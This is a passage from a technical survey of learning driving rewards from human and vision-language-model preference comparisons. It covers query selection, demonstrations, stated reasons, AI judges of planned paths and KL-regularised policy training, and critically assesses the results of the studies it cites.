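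A badly chosen pair gives no new information. If A saves 1 second and B adds 80 centimetres, the clips tie at about 0.89. The first answer has already ruled out everything above 0.5, so the rater is sure to pick B. If random pairs had tie points spread evenly between 0 and 1, narrowing the remaining range to an average width of 1/8 would take 14 random pairs or three well-chosen ones. Narrowing it to 1/128 would take 254 random pairs or seven well-chosen ones.

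Real raters make mistakes, so each answer makes some values of w more likely than others but rules none out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with w = 0.25 picks B in the first pair 88 per cent of the time, and a rater with w = 0.75 picks it 12 per cent of the time. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, a choice of B makes 0.25 about seven times as likely as 0.75.

### Removing as much of the belief as possible

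Sadigh and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for driving in 2017. They pointed out that the learned reward depends strongly on which scenes and drives the rater has seen, so their algorithm designs the scene as well as the two drives. Bıyık and Sadigh set out the steps:

1. Draw a large sample of possible weights from the current belief. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000.
2. Search for a starting position, a path for the other car and two sequences of controls that together make the most useful question.
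3. Show the rater the two drives and record the choice.
4. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a rater with those weights would have given this answer, then return to step 1.

The usefulness of a question in step 2 is the *volume* it removes. The volume removed by an answer q is

1 − (average of P(q | w) over the belief),

which is the share of the belief that disappears in step 4 before the algorithm rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Since nobody knows which answer the rater will give, the algorithm takes the smaller of the two volumes and looks for the pair that makes it as large as possible. At the start of the example, the pair with 4 seconds against 40 centimetres removes half the belief whichever clip the rater picks. The pair with 1 second against 80 centimetres removes only 15 per cent if the rater picks B, as most raters would.

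In simulated driving, this method approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not design new drives to ask about. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions it needs.

Researchers usually measure progress in such simulations by *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learned ones. It is 1 when the two sets of weights imply the same trade-offs and 0 when they are unrelated. With real raters the true weights are unknown, so researchers ask people whether they like the driving that the learned weights produce.

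### When the best question is impossible to answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a useless question, which is to show the rater the same clip twice. Whatever the weights, the rater picks each copy half the time, so either answer removes half the volume. But it removes the same fraction from every set of weights, so the belief is unchanged after rescaling.

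The method worked in practice because the search in step 2 is imperfect and usually stops at another pair. That pair can still be very hard to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect judge's answer would halve the range, but a real person can't tell these two speeds apart.

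The proof assumes the logistic model of choice. Bıyık and Sadigh speed up their sampling with a cruder formula, which assigns an answer probability 1 under any weights that agree with it. If a team also used that formula to choose questions, a question comparing two identical clips would remove nothing.

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the question with the highest *information gain* instead:

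information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how uncertain the algorithm's prediction of the answer is, and the second measures how unsure the rater would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good question is easy for the rater to answer, but the algorithm can't predict the answer.

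The two rules score the following pairs very differently, starting from the belief that w is anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Pair | Volume removed, at least | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.4 s against 4 cm | 50% | 0.01 bits |
| 4 s against 40 cm | 50% | 0.45 bits |
| 8 s against 80 cm | 50% | 0.70 bits |

All four pairs tie at w = 0.5, so volume removal scores them equally. Information gain is highest for the last pair, where most raters would have a clear preference. Even that pair provides less than one bit, because raters with w near 0.5 would still find it hard to choose.

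*Asking Easy Questions* tested both rules on simulated raters and real people. In simulations with 100 randomly generated sets of true weights, information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks, one of which was driving. The simulated raters made errors at exactly the rate the information gain rule assumes, which favours that rule. Adding an "about equal" button reduced wrong answers under both rules. It helped volume removal most, because identical clips no longer got the top score.

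Fifteen people then answered 30 questions each in a two-dimensional driving simulator, 15 from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier to answer (p < 0.005) and said less often that they couldn't tell the options in them apart (p < 0.05). At the end they compared two drives, one optimised for the reward learned under each rule, and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers had asked them to rank the driving features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so people who haven't done this may answer less consistently under either rule.

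Choosing the question with the most information gain at each step, without planning ahead, is not proven to come close to the best possible sequence. The 2019 paper claimed this guarantee, but the longer journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), withdraws it. The guarantee needs a stronger mathematical property, which covers sequences where each question depends on earlier answers. Information gain lacks this property, so the case for it rests on the experiments. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the volume removed, which is a poor measure of how well the algorithm learns.

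### When to stop

Information gain also provides a rule for ending the session. The team has to decide the minimum number of bits that would justify the rater's time on each question, such as 0.1 for a question that takes a few seconds. It stops when every remaining question would provide less than its minimum. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that, given the chosen minimums, this is the right time to stop, in expectation, for this method of choosing questions.

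The cost can also depend on the question. In simulations, the researchers assigned a lower cost to pairs that differed much more in one feature than in the others. Such pairs are easier to interpret and reduce the risk that an update changes the wrong weight, as in the earlier braking example. The experiments on stopping used only simulated raters, and the researchers set the baseline cost from the point at which learning had levelled off for a previous simulated group.

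*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people about what the robot has learned. A passenger who keeps seeing obviously bad options may conclude that the car has learned nothing.

### Asking ten questions at a time

The rater has to wait while the computer chooses each question. In the driving simulator, Bıyık and Sadigh found that the original method, which chooses questions one at a time, took an average of 79.2 seconds per question. Choosing ten at once reduced this to about 5.5 seconds per question, which cuts the computing time for 70 questions from 92 minutes to about six and a half. Several raters can also answer a batch in parallel if the team wants one reward function for everybody.

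The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near copies of one another, so asking about all ten doesn't work well. Bıyık and Sadigh start with 500,000 random pairs and keep the 200 with the most uncertain answers. They then find the two most similar pairs, discard the less informative one, and repeat until ten are left. On a simple artificial task, this method learned more per question than taking the top ten. It learned less than choosing questions one at a time, as one would expect, because the algorithm can't use the answer to question 1 when it chooses question 2.

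Part of the speed-up comes from searching a ready-made list of pairs instead of designing each question from scratch, as the slower method did. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this may bias the timing comparison. They argue that choosing questions one at a time would be slow even with a list, because the algorithm has to update its sample of weights after every answer.

They also had ten people answer 150 questions each about simulated driving. The reward had four features: keeping to the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible steering in one scenario with the speed fixed. Eight of the ten people ended up with similar weights. Of the remaining two, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. No comparison group answered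 random questions, so the study shows that 70 questions can be enough but not how many the method saved.

### A demonstration first

A single demonstration can narrow the belief before the first question. Palan and colleagues assume that people tend to demonstrate drives that score well under their own reward, but not perfectly. The starting probability of each set of weights w is then proportional to

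exp(β × score of the demonstration under w),

where β measures how much to trust the demonstrator. With β at zero, the demonstration has no effect.

In the driving simulator, one demonstration followed by ten questions reached the same alignment as 30 questions without a demonstration. Three demonstrations were better than one only during the first ten questions. On a simulated robot arm, three were worse than one, because poor demonstrations made the algorithm more confident in the wrong weights. Both the demonstrations and the answers came from simulated users. (The real people in the study, 15 of them, trained a robot arm.)

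The saving of 20 questions is probably optimistic for cars, because the simulated demonstration came from a program that tried to maximise the true reward. Real drivers differ systematically from such a program. The students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, so a demonstration from one of them would give a wrong initial estimate of the reward, and the first few questions would be needed to correct it.

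Palan and colleagues partly address this by keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question and replacing it with any new drive the rater prefers. Ten such questions achieved as much as about 20 ordinary ones when the simulated demonstration was good, and as much as well over 25 when it was poor. Asking for a full ranking also helped, and the algorithm learned as much from a ranking of three drives as from a choice of the best of five.

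The demonstration should come before the questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration provides the same information at either point, but the algorithm can use an earlier one to choose better questions. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, the benefit of this order was consistent but small.

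### Asking which feature mattered

When a rater also names the feature most responsible for a choice, Basu and colleagues use that reason to update the belief. They assume that the chance of naming feature f is proportional to

exp(β × weight of f × difference in f between the clips),

so people tend to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot. If the rater names braking, the probability of weights that put more emphasis on braking goes up.

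The driving reward had seven features, including distance from the lane centre, distance from the road edge, speed and a preference for the right-hand lane. Ten students each answered 20 questions with the reason for their choice and 20 without. Each student then compared two drives, one from each learned reward, in each of ten new scenes. They chose the drive from the reward learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time.

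This comparison gives each method the same number of questions, but a rater who also gives a reason is answering two questions each time. A fairer test would give each method the same amount of the rater's time. If naming a feature takes as long as comparing another pair, the 20 questions with reasons should be tested against 40 without. The study doesn't include that test.

Letting people skip the reason when they weren't sure, as the real students could, also helped. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the algorithm assigned 80 per cent of the final probability to weights close to the truth when raters could skip, compared with 60 per cent when they had to answer. But when Basu and colleagues made the algorithm account for possible skips in choosing its questions, the figure fell to 23 per cent. They had expected this more realistic model of the rater to do better, and suspected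 that it interacts badly with volume removal.

The method depends on features that people understand, such as "distance to the cyclist." A number computed inside a neural network would not be a sensible option on a menu.

### Corrections and justifications

People in a moving car often express preferences without waiting for a question. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a physical correction with a spoken reason in one Bayesian update. In general, if the push and the words are independent given the person's preferences, such an update has the form

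P(w | push, words) ∝ P(push | w) × P(words | w) × P(w).

Suppose a passenger nudges the wheel to the left as the car passes a parked van and a cyclist. The passenger might want more room for the cyclist, dislike being close to the van, or prefer the middle of the road. If these explanations start out equally likely, and the probabilities of such a push under them are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the push alone can't separate the first two. If the passenger also says "give her some room", and the probabilities of that remark are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability that the cyclist was the reason rises to 87 per cent. The size of the push then helps to show how much room the passenger wants, which the remark doesn't specify.

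Another approach, from 2026, learns from preferences with justifications and uses a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop. A justification serves the same purpose as the menu of features. Speaking freely is more natural than choosing from a menu, but software has to work out which part of the reward a remark refers to. If it wrongly takes "her" to mean a pedestrian on the pavement, the update will change the wrong weight.

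### Asking only when the answer matters

The car can also wait to ask questions until it faces a decision. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, train driving policies for a range of preferences in advance. During a drive, the car keeps a belief about its passenger's preferences and can ask the passenger to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and moving one lane to the right. It asks only if knowing the answer before it acts would improve its expected return by more than a threshold. This improvement is called the *expected value of information*.

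Suppose the car is stuck behind a slower one, and its passenger is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 points to a hurried passenger and 2 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 8. If the car doesn't ask which kind the passenger is, either action has an expected value of 6. If it asks and the passenger answers correctly, it can overtake for 10 points or slow down for 8, an average of 9, so the question is worth 3 points. If slowing down were better for both kinds of passenger, the question would be worth nothing, however uncertain the passenger's type was, but an information-gain rule might still select it.

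(The printed formula finds the best action separately for each possible passenger before averaging, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The calculation here follows the paper's description in words.)

Myers and colleagues tested this on 22 people in a highway simulation where the car had five possible actions. The participants first stated their preferred lane and speed, and whether lane or speed mattered more. They then had five drives with each of three methods, without knowing which method was in use. In one alternative method, participants got questions at random moments, and in the other, they got questions whenever the car's estimate of the value of its best action was very uncertain.

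| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Immediate repeats of a question | 0 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Average difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important points", out of 7 | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |

The number of questions hardly differs between the first and last columns, partly because the researchers had tuned the methods in simulation to ask about equally often. But similar numbers of questions brought the car closer to the stated speed. Most of the uncertainty method's questions repeated the previous one. It kept asking because uncertainty remained, even when another answer was unlikely to help.

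The passenger's choice depends on what each action is expected to lead to, so this model is close to the regret model of preferences. It also assumes that the passenger answers at once. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 75 metres while a passenger takes three seconds to decide, and the gap in the next lane may close in that time. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting useful questions several steps ahead. For now, the method is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to overtake on an empty motorway, than to urgent ones, such as how to respond when a cyclist swerves.

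### From four features to a camera

Most of these savings were measured on very simple driving tasks. Bıyık, Palan and their colleagues used a top-down simulator with one other vehicle and four hand-picked features. The study of reasons used seven features and also had only one other car. Myers and colleagues used a crowded highway and neural-network policies, but the preferences still depended on a few properties such as lane, speed and following distance. In all of these studies, the designers decided in advance what could matter to the rater.

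Every step is harder when the reward is a neural network that takes camera images as input. A thousand samples can represent a belief about four weights reasonably well, but not a belief about millions of parameters. The algorithm can instead use an ensemble of networks and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. Bıyık and Sadigh note that researchers have tried choosing questions by the variance of the reward estimates, but that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions needed. Each question also needs realistic video, so choosing from recorded clips is easier than designing a scene with exactly the right trade-off.

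We can't work out how many comparisons such a reward needs by counting its parameters. Each answer provides at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ reward functions. Estimating three trade-offs to one part in 16 each therefore takes at least 12 answers. The same calculation gives 2,400 answers for the 600 parameters in the learned feature of Katz and colleagues, yet 70 training answers per driver were enough to improve its predictions. Many settings of a network produce nearly the same reward, and the answers only have to distinguish rewards that differ in practice. A reward that uses a pretrained vision network may need even fewer answers if the team fits only a small final layer and the network already represents what raters care about.

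Christiano and colleagues collected hundreds to thousands of comparisons per task, and Zhuang and colleagues collected 2,000 for their driving baseline. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues say that rewards with less built-in structure need a tremendous amount of data, though they are referring to learning from demonstrations. The comparison counts are only a rough guide to what a car on city streets would need, because its reward has to cover cyclists, roadworks and ambulances as well as lane changes.

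A team can estimate how many answers it needs by fitting the reward to 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 answers and checking each version on the same held-out pairs. If accuracy is still rising at 2,000, more answers should help. The held-out pairs should be a random sample of the driving the reward will be used to score, because an active method picks unusual or difficult pairs, and accuracy on those can be misleading. The team also needs to check rare situations separately. If one clip in 1,000 contains an ambulance, a random set of 2,000 pairs has about four such clips, and overall accuracy could level off long before the reward is accurate on clips with ambulances. Active selection can help, but only if the pool contains enough of these clips.

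## Using vision-language models as judges in place of people

A reward function for city driving may need far more comparisons than a few raters can supply. For *Gen-Drive*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) collected 50 comparisons for each of 5,000 driving scenes, or 250,000 in all. People would need 1,250 hours to make that many at 18 seconds each, roughly the pace of the three raters in Zhuang and colleagues' study. A vision-language model (VLM) costs much less. In *CoRe*, a study of robot arms, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) paid an average of $0.37 per training run for all their VLM calls.

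A VLM may also account for things that a rule-based score leaves out. The PDM score is computed from a map and the labelled positions of other road users, so a police officer waving cars around an accident counts only as an obstacle. A VLM may recognise the officer's signal in the camera image.

A VLM's answer is still only a prediction of what people would say. The model learned from human writing and pictures, so it may reproduce common opinions about driving, but researchers need human answers to check whether it does so in a particular kind of scene. Several of the projects below collected few or no human answers.

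### From camera images to a choice

Huang and colleagues' labels came from rules and a VLM, although they describe their data as human preferences. Software compared the two paths in each pair and checked them for collisions and for leaving the road. If this didn't settle the label, GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, decided. It received a front camera image and two top-down maps, each covering 100 by 100 metres and showing one planned path in green. The prompt also listed the planned positions, headings and speeds at half-second intervals. GPT-4o had to pick the better plan or rate them equally good, and then justify its answer.

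A VLM writes its reply one token at a time, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't have influenced the verdict. In Huang and colleagues' sample reply, GPT-4o picks the path with more turning and speed changes, citing these as a sign of responsiveness to heavy traffic. The printed part of the reply doesn't mention any vehicle that the path avoids, and a passenger might call the same path erratic.

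Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, put the reasoning first. Their policy is a Waymo model that forecasts motion, and it proposes 12 paths for the car's next five seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a VLM from Google, receives a panorama from three front-facing cameras, with one frame for the current moment and four from the preceding seconds. It also gets a composite image of 12 top-down maps with one path on each, the car's speed and the route instruction. The prompt then takes it through seven steps:

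1. Describe the road, weather and time of day.
2. Find the critical objects and say where they are.
3. Work out how these objects affect one another.
4. Predict what the moving ones will do.
5. Name the risks to the car.
6. Recommend a manoeuvre.
7. Choose one of the 12 paths by its number.

When the car is behind the cyclist, the VLM might detect an oncoming lorry, predict that the cyclist will ride straight on, identify a sideswipe as the main risk, recommend staying in the lane, and choose a path that follows the cyclist at a steady speed. If it makes a bad choice, an engineer can look for the faulty step in its written reasoning, though that reasoning may not be what produced the choice.

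Choosing one path gives 11 preference pairs, because that path counts as better than each of the 11 others. *VL-DPO* used these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without fitting a separate reward model.

### How good the VLM's choices were

Before training on the choices, the team scored them with the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which measures how close a path is to those that Waymo's raters scored highly.

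| Path taken from the policy's 12 proposals | RFS |
|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 7.083 |
| The one the policy considers likeliest | 7.228 |
| The most central one | 7.292 |
| The VLM's choice | 7.297 |

The VLM's choice beats the most likely path by 0.96 per cent. It also beats a random choice, which would score about 7.08 on average. But it beats the most central path by only 0.005 points, so a simple geometric rule that needs no camera images or reasoning does about as well on this measure.

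Average displacement error (ADE) improved more, from 3.19 to 2.95 metres. The team explains that, inside a rated path's trust region, a chosen path can be closer to the best human-rated path without earning more RFS points. This improvement doesn't establish that people would have made the VLM's choices. Testing that would require people to choose from the same 12 paths.

Training on the choices had a larger effect.

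| Further training | RFS | ADE, metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| VLM pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitating the path that raters scored highest | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then VLM pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the starting ADE as 3.20 metres.)

The main result is an 11.94 per cent rise in RFS, from 7.29 to 8.16. Nearly two-thirds of that rise came from imitating paths that people had rated. Without imitation, the VLM's pairs raised RFS by 0.15 and moved the planned paths about 0.7 metres further from the top-rated ones. The experiment therefore supports adding VLM pairs to human ratings much more strongly than it supports replacing human ratings with them.

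A simpler label did almost as well. In another run, the VLM only named one of 11 manoeuvres, such as a left lane change, and the policy took this as an extra input. This run reached an RFS of 8.06 and an ADE of 2.72 metres. Unlike the preference pairs, which are needed only during training, this approach needs the VLM to run while the car drives. But the result suggests that much of the VLM's value may come from recognising which manoeuvre a scene requires.

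### Eleven pairs against three

Surprisingly, the VLM's pairs led to a higher RFS than pairs from the human raters whose scores define RFS. *VL-DPO* suggests that the VLM's 11 systematic comparisons per scene teach the policy more about what to avoid than the three human comparisons, which may be noisy.

That may be right, but the experiment changed more than the judge. The VLM compared the policy's own proposals, while the raters had scored paths from a separate pool, and the number of pairs also differed. No run controlled for either difference, so the result can't show that the VLM judges driving better than people do.

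The pair counts also exaggerate the difference in information. Choosing one of 12 equally likely options provides log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, and ranking three paths provides log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The VLM therefore supplied at most 1.4 times as much information per scene, though it supplied 3.7 times as many pairs. The VLM also had to pick a single winner, so if three of the 12 paths were equally good, training pushed the policy away from two of them.

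Further runs could separate these explanations. The team could train on only three of the VLM's 11 pairs, or have people choose from the same 12 paths. It could also automatically make the most central path the winner in every scene, since that path already scores within 0.005 points of the VLM's choice. If training on those winners also produced an RFS of about 8.16, the VLM's reasoning would have added no measurable benefit.

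The better ADE from human pairs doesn't settle the question either. The team measured ADE against the top-rated human path, which is the preferred path in two of the three pairs from each scene, so training on those pairs should bring the policy closer to it.

### Which scenes had human ratings

*VL-DPO* does not specify where the human ratings used for training came from. The imitation run and the human-pairs run both needed rated paths, but the public dataset that Xu and colleagues describe in *WOD-E2E* has ratings only for its validation recordings. *VL-DPO* lists both the training and the validation recordings and reports testing on held-out ratings.

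Most of the team worked at Waymo, so they may have had unreleased ratings for the training recordings. They may instead have split the 479 validation recordings into two groups, which would leave fewer for testing and make the 0.15-point difference less certain. If any recording was used for both training and testing, every score that depends on imitation would be too high. The run that used only VLM pairs avoids this problem because it needed no human ratings for training.

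The team also warns against comparing its 8.16 with public leaderboard scores, because its policy learned from a large internal dataset and received road maps and traffic-light states from Waymo's own systems.

### Learning to predict the PDM score

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM, with about one billion parameters, as a judge that scores each path on seven measures. Rules supply the training labels for the five parts of the PDM score and for command following, which checks whether a path ends close enough to the recorded one, measured sideways. Qwen3.5, a VLM with 35 billion parameters, labels the seventh measure, legality, as 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for doing neither.

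Qwen3.5 also writes explanations of the scores. Its prompt includes the scores and a camera image on which software has drawn the path and marked any point where the rules detected a collision or a departure from the road. The explanations therefore justify results that the rules have already produced. If the dataset's labels omit a pedestrian, the rules detect no collision, the image has no mark, and Qwen3.5 is unlikely to identify the problem. The small judge then learns from these explanations, using images without the drawn path or marks.

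Recordings of ordinary driving contain few failures, so Chen and colleagues added paths from a library and from existing planners. On 5,000 test samples, the judge matched 80.6 per cent of the collision labels and 81.2 per cent of the road-area labels. None of the general-purpose VLMs they tested exceeded about 64 per cent on either. But an error on either label can change a PDM score from good to zero, or the reverse. The judge also matched 97.6 per cent of the legality labels, though another VLM had produced those labels. Most of the paths were legal, so a judge that labelled every path legal would also have scored well.

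Chen and colleagues then used the predicted PDM score to train three driving policies, whose actual PDM scores rose from 80.8 to 82.2, from 85.6 to 86.8 and from 89.1 to 90.7. For the two lower-scoring policies, this was roughly half the gain from training on the PDM formula itself, which raised their scores to 83.3 and 87.9. These gains are not evidence about human preferences, because the judge had learned to predict the components of the score that the benchmark uses. They do show that a model can estimate part of the formula from a camera image, which is useful where nobody has labelled the surrounding traffic.

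The team also trained a policy for Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark whose scenes the judge had not seen.

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate, % | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| PDM score predicted by the judge | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| PDM score computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Computed score plus the judge's legality and command scores | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

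The vision-language model judge was most useful when it supplied information that the formula lacked. Comfort fell under all three rewards, and it fell most where the driving score rose most. Passengers, who did not help set the reward, might well object to losing comfort for a higher driving score.

The judge was less successful at choosing among finished plans. When one policy proposed four paths per scene, picking the best path every time would have raised its PDM score by 2.7 points, but the judge's picks raised it by 0.2.

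### Checking judges against a person's choices

Song and colleagues test this more directly in *DriveCritic*. They compared their single annotator's labels for the 1,166 test pairs with the choices of several automatic judges, including an extended PDM score that adds terms such as lane-keeping.

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator, % |
|---|---|
| Extended PDM score | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, before special training | 48.0 |
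| OpenAI o3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.2 |
| Image classifier trained on the dataset | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after special training | 76.0 |
| Always choosing the recorded human path | 78.2 |

The last row follows from the label counts, since the annotator preferred the human path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs.

The rule-based formula does worse than chance because the team looked for scenes that it was likely to misjudge. In the 503 pairs that differ only in progress, the alternative path always covers more ground and is otherwise perfect, so the formula always ranks it higher. The annotator preferred it in only 39.6 per cent of cases. This result identifies a weakness in the formula but does not show how often the formula is wrong in ordinary driving.

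Qwen2.5-VL improved a great deal with training, but it still agreed with the annotator slightly less often than the fixed rule in the last row. It couldn't apply that rule directly, because the team shuffled the two paths and didn't mark which was the recording. It may still have learned to recognise recordings. In 2,626 of the 4,564 training pairs, the team labelled the human path as better without anyone judging the pair. The alternatives came from a fixed library, so they may look less natural than a path somebody drove in that scene. Testing the model on pairs of library paths would show whether it had learned to judge driving or just to recognise recordings.

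GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938 training pairs, using instructions the team distilled from the annotator's guideline. With these instructions, its labels matched 82 per cent of the annotator's verified labels. The 55.2 per cent in the table comes from a more general prompt and may cover a different mix of pairs, but the gap suggests that much of GPT-5's disagreement with the annotator arose because that prompt didn't specify which criteria to apply. If so, whoever writes the guideline decides how cautious the car should be, as with human raters. Agreement would probably be lower than 82 per cent on new scenes, because the guideline was developed on the same pairs used to measure it.

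Accounts of where such labels came from can differ. *DriveJudge* (2026), which presents a VLM that can call on rule-based checks when a scene requires them, uses 862 *DriveCritic* pairs and attributes the labels to GPT-4 with human verification. According to Song and colleagues, a person labelled the test pairs, and GPT-5 labelled only part of the training set. The *DriveJudge* team removed further pairs without a clear preference, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

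### Errors particular to machine judges

A VLM's answer can depend on the order of the options. When Song and colleagues swapped the two paths in every pair, their trained judge's accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0 per cent before and 76.5 per cent after. But it changed its choice in 18.2 per cent of pairs. Each of those pairs was right in exactly one order, so the share that was right in both orders is

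(76.0 + 76.5 − 18.2)/2 ≈ 67 per cent.

Asking the judge about every pair in both orders and discarding pairs with contradictory answers would leave 82 per cent of the pairs, and the judge would be right on about 82 per cent of those. This doubles the number of calls, which adds little cost, but it probably removes many of the hardest pairs. A prompt with 12 numbered paths needs a similar check that repeats the question with the paths in a different order each time.

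Judges can also miss motion. The *DriveCritic* judge receives no earlier frames, and Song and colleagues warn that it may misread a changing traffic light. Robot-arm experiments by Ni and colleagues suggest that video helps. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare pairs of single images and pairs of videos, and checked whether it preferred the one in which the robot had made more progress.

| | Correct, % | Wrong, % | No preference, % |
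|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 41.6 | 15.6 | 42.8 |
| Videos | 51.5 | 15.0 | 33.5 |

When the model stated a preference between videos, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Progress is an imperfect standard, however. Ni and colleagues describe a robot that drives in a nail with the handle of the hammer. A judge could mark this down for bad technique, but the test would count its answer as wrong.

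Their system, CoRe, uses the VLM's labels in two ways. A language model writes several candidate reward formulas, and the system keeps the one that agrees with the most labels. A neural network also learns from the labels and adds a second reward based on images. On seven tasks with rigid objects, the average success rate was 83 per cent with the formula alone, 59 per cent with the network alone and 99 per cent with both. The benchmark's hand-written reward also reached 99 per cent. As in *DriveReward*, the VLM's judgements worked best alongside an explicit formula. Driving may be harder than tasks such as opening a drawer, because a camera can't show whether a cyclist felt safe.

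The most serious problem with using a VLM as a judge is that it can repeat a mistake across thousands of labels. A careless human rater affects only some of the labels, and other raters may compensate. If one VLM labels all 250,000 pairs and mistakes lively steering for alertness, the reward model learns that preference, and training then favors paths that exploit it.

Huang and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from their rules and GPT-4o, and used it both to fine-tune the policy and to choose among its plans. On nuPlan's closed-loop test, the score rose from 85.1 before fine-tuning to 87.5 after 1,000 steps, then fell to 84.6 after 1,500 and 81.2 after 2,000. They suggest that the policy had begun to exploit the reward. They stopped at 1,000 steps because nuPlan's score, which is separate from the reward model, had peaked there, and a project that relied only on its judge would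 have missed the decline.

The results also give some reason to use a VLM's labels. When the policy produced a single plan, it scored 86.3 on nuPlan after fine-tuning on the learned reward and 85.5 after fine-tuning on the PDM score. But nuPlan's score is also rule-based, and a planner built entirely from rules scored 91.2, so this comparison doesn't show which policy's driving people would prefer.

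### The human sample that is still needed

A VLM can reasonably replace people when the criterion is already agreed and the answer is visible, such as whether the car took the wrong turn or ran a red light. It can also sort large numbers of scenes so that people can focus on the difficult ones. The evidence that it can replace people is much weaker for questions such as how hard to brake or how much room to leave a cyclist. Passengers may also disagree with each other, which a single verdict does not show.

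The team should check the judge the same way it checks human raters, on a random sample of the pairs the judge has labelled. The people who label the sample shouldn't see the judge's answers or explanations first, because a fluent argument might sway them. The team can then see whether the judge agrees with these people as often as they agree with one another.

Each type of rare situation again needs its own sample. With 100 pairs per type, an agreement rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious weakness. Pairs on which the judge and the rule-based score disagree are also worth sampling separately. The team should repeat the check once training has changed the driving.

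Adding a second VLM helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 per cent of two-way choices and their errors are independent. They agree on 68 per cent of the pairs, and both are wrong on about 6 per cent of those. If people reject 20 per cent of the choices the judges agree on, the judges' errors are probably correlated.

Editing the scene can help to explain why two vision-language judges prefer one path over another. An engineer can take a pair in which one path passes close to a cyclist, remove the cyclist from the images and the map, and ask people and both judges to choose again. If people switch to the faster path and both judges keep their original answer, the cyclist probably had little influence on the judges' choice.

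## Training the driving policy on the learned preferences

Once people, rules or a VLM have judged enough paths, the team uses those judgements to train the driving policy. It usually starts with a policy that has already learned to drive by imitation, because a few thousand judgements are too few to teach steering from scratch. Four training methods are common.

| Route | What it needs | When it suits |
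|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward | A reward that can score any new path | The reward is reliable beyond the judged clips, and the policy has to try many paths |
| DPO on pairs | Better and worse paths, and the probability the policy gives each | The team has many pairs but no reward model or simulator |
| Choosing among plans at run time | A scorer fast enough to run in the car | The policy proposes good paths but ranks them badly |
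| Learning from takeovers | A safety driver, in a car or a simulator | People can correct the driving more easily than they can judge clips |

### A reward with a penalty for change

A reward model is reliable only for driving similar to the clips that people judged. Training therefore usually includes a penalty for straying from the reference policy, π_ref. For a scene x and a planned path y, it looks for the policy π that maximises

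J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the paths that π proposes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

This problem has an exact solution. Let

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

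r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective turns it into

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence can't be negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

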